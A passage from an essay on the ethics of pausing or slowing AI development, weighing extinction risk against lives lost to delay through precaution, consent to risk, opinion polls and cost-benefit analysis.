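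Here too, Greaves and colleagues separate ambiguity about the world from ambiguity about one's own contribution. Donors who dislike ambiguity about their own contribution may prefer health charities, because trials have measured what those charities achieve. But the likelihood of extinction is already unknown, and there is no particular reason to think that trying to prevent it makes the fate of the world more ambiguous.

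Maximin, which ignores probabilities and picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, is little use here. Everyone might die whether or not we slow AI, so if we count only survivors, maximin treats a 20 percent chance of catastrophe the same as a one in a billion chance. If we count years of life instead, it favours any delay that postpones the worst case, even one that makes AI no safer. If the worst case is a permanent tyranny that could arise only from enforcing a pause, maximin rejects the pause however unlikely the tyranny is.

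### When precaution can guide a choice

The precautionary principle is supposed to help when we know too little to calculate. According to a version quoted in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), we should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. This version seems to count clearly against racing to build superintelligence.

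But a pause could also lead to catastrophe by a plausible mechanism, such as moving the work into secret military programmes. Hundreds of millions of deaths from disease during a long delay would be a catastrophe too. If the principle applies to every option, it forbids going fast, slowing down and everything in between. If it applies only to new technology, we need a reason to treat deaths caused by new technology differently from deaths it could have prevented.

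A narrower principle avoids some of this trouble. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, discuss a principle for catastrophes that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed, based on John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. It applies only if:

- we have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- we care fairly little about what we could gain beyond what the cautious option secures;
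- the other options could have outcomes that we cannot accept; and
- those outcomes are realistic possibilities.

Hopster, writing about climate policy, says that scholars of precaution all agree on the last condition, even if they disagree about the rest. This condition rules out Pascal's mugger, but AI catastrophe probably meets it, since many researchers describe how it could happen and put its chance at several percent or more. Hopster would use precaution where cost–benefit analysis gives no answer. AI is a good candidate because estimates of the risk range from 4 to 75 percent.

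The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Healthy 20-year-olds would lose little by waiting five years for better medicine, so they may not care much about getting it sooner, but people with terminal cancer would lose their lives. The cautious option must also pose no realistic risk of catastrophe. A permanent worldwide ban meets neither condition, but a few months of testing before a launch comes close to meeting both, because few people would die during the pause and it would be unlikely to cause a war or a dictatorship.

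This principle also gives a different kind of answer from the break-even reduction. Under it, developers should not launch until catastrophe is no longer a realistic possibility, whether that takes three months or thirty years. As the wait gets longer and more people die, the condition about gains becomes harder to satisfy, and the principle eventually stops applying.

### Risking other people's lives

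Pettigrew also asks whose attitude to risk should count when a decision affects everyone. He imagines the leader of eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. If the leader slips, everyone will be badly hurt. Five would go on and three would turn back, but the leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that we should give extra weight to the more cautious people our choices affect.

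Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people will share this intuition, but offer a simpler explanation for it: the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm that they haven't accepted. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who agrees to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is. They add that Pettigrew's rule fails for future people, because our choices affect who will be born and how cautious they will be. If going fast would produce a cautious population and slowing down would produce a daring one, whichever we chose could be wrong under the rule.

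They don't claim that there really is a duty to avoid imposing such risks. The consent argument for slowing AI requires such a duty, because it says developers may not expose everyone to a serious risk of death that hardly anyone has accepted. The argument doesn't require counting future generations or multiplying a small probability by a large number.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Haggstrom (2025) compares AI developers to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first. Haggstrom accepts that the benefits of AI are much larger than five minutes, and that nobody knows the probability of an AI disaster.

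The argument holds only if the risk is serious, since we accept the tiny risks that drivers impose on strangers. Haggstrom would not object to a one in 10^30 chance that a new model ends civilization. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept at most a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. Haggstrom does not give his own limit, but considers the current risk far above it. He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

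Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and risky surgery makes consent look more important, because surgeons normally need the patient's permission. But a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having it, whereas a decision about whether to build superintelligence applies to all eight billion people.

Haggstrom acknowledges that if everyone had a veto, a single refusal would block any project that affects the whole world. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests that agreement from a solid majority of the world's population is the least we should expect. This is more workable than a veto but is no longer consent in the medical sense, since it is less clear why a majority that may accept the risk for itself may also impose it on everyone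 else.

#### What polls can tell us about consent

No country has held a vote like the one Haggstrom describes, so polls are the closest substitute. In recent polls, many more Americans have said that AI is developing too fast than too slowly. Most people have no special knowledge of AI, so their answers are poor evidence of how dangerous it is, but they are better evidence about consent. Given these polls, developers cannot plausibly claim that the American public has agreed to their current pace.

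Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still reject a ten-year delay. People might also answer a survey question differently if it mentioned cures for cancer, or a 20 percent risk of extinction. People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America tend to be more nervous. Americans therefore can't refuse consent on behalf of the world, just as a few companies can't give it.

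### Whether blocking a cure also needs consent

People with fatal illnesses have not agreed to a pause either. In the comments on Bostrom's 2026 paper, a defender of faster development argued that anyone who blocks a cure harms the patients who die without it, whether or not we call their deaths a "foregone benefit".

Another commenter replied that causing a death is different from failing to prevent one. Cancer patients can sue a factory that gave them the disease, but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure or an agency that refused to fund the work. Most people would blame the disease for the deaths that the cure would have prevented.

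The defender of speed answered that a pause differs from retirement because a government would be stopping willing researchers by force. Someone who prevents an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head has surely harmed the patient. The other commenter agreed about the surgeon but denied that force explains the harm. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, without using force. And forcing a scientist to retire wrongs the scientist, but patients had no right to the discoveries the scientist would have made.

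The surgeon example is powerful because the operation endangers only the patient. Suppose instead that an ambulance driver can reach the hospital in time only by driving through a crowd. A police officer who blocks the road may condemn the patient to death, but the patient has no right to a rescue that might kill bystanders who haven't agreed to it. AI with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone is more like the ambulance. But if the risk is as small as Barnett believes, and a pause would hardly reduce it, the pause is more like the gun. The defender of speed admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

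So the reply about cures doesn't defeat the consent argument, but it does show that the argument needs an estimate of the risk. The consent argument also applies more clearly to developers than to governments. A company that waits 14 days before using a new model only postpones its help, whereas a company that launches a dangerous model may kill people. A government that imposes a pause neither builds the AI nor causes the cancer. It has to choose between protecting people from the developers and letting them have the medicine sooner.

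The moral difference between causing deaths and failing to prevent them can be a matter of degree. Suppose a death that AI causes counts as twice as bad as a death from disease that AI could have prevented. If we count only people now alive, a ten-year delay then has to cut the risk by about 2.7 percentage points, instead of 7.2, to be worthwhile. This makes a delay much easier to justify, but a one-point cut would still not be enough.

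### What citizens would pay for safety

Governments rarely ask for consent to particular risks, but they estimate how much people would pay to reduce them. US agencies put a value on saving a life using evidence such as the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley use these figures in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter at all.

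They propose a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, including vaccine research, better detection of new diseases and AI safety research. They expect these measures to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

- A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine Americans, so the measures save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
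- At $7 million a life, the low end of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it by 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80 percent of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, which is enough to cover the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic, and its benefits would be more than five times the cost. The 0.1-point figure is their own judgment, but the argument doesn't rely on a vast future or on the lives of foreigners.

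The same reasoning gives less support to delay, because delay would itself lead to deaths. In the running example, a year's delay would lead to about 2.2 million American deaths in expectation if Americans died at the world average rate. Valued at $7 million each, those lives come to about $15 trillion, nearly 40 times the cost of Shulman and Thornley's programme. A cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points easily justifies the programme but not the delay, which would need a cut of about 0.67 points, as in the present-lives argument.

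Shulman and Thornley themselves warn that very cautious regulation of new technology could deprive people of cures for diseases. They list this among the burdens of a policy built on the overwhelming importance of future generations, and they think voters would reject such a policy. Their warning doesn't rule out a slowdown that would save more present lives than it would lose. A five-year slowdown would meet that test if it halved a 20 percent risk.

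The $15 trillion figure is also based on the assumption that AI would end death as soon as it arrived. If AI would prevent only one in 40 of those deaths in its first year, and the delay postponed only that first year's benefits, the monetary value of the lost lives would be about the same as the cost of the programme. Cost–benefit analysis could then support a year's delay for a cut of 0.1 points, if the economic losses were small.
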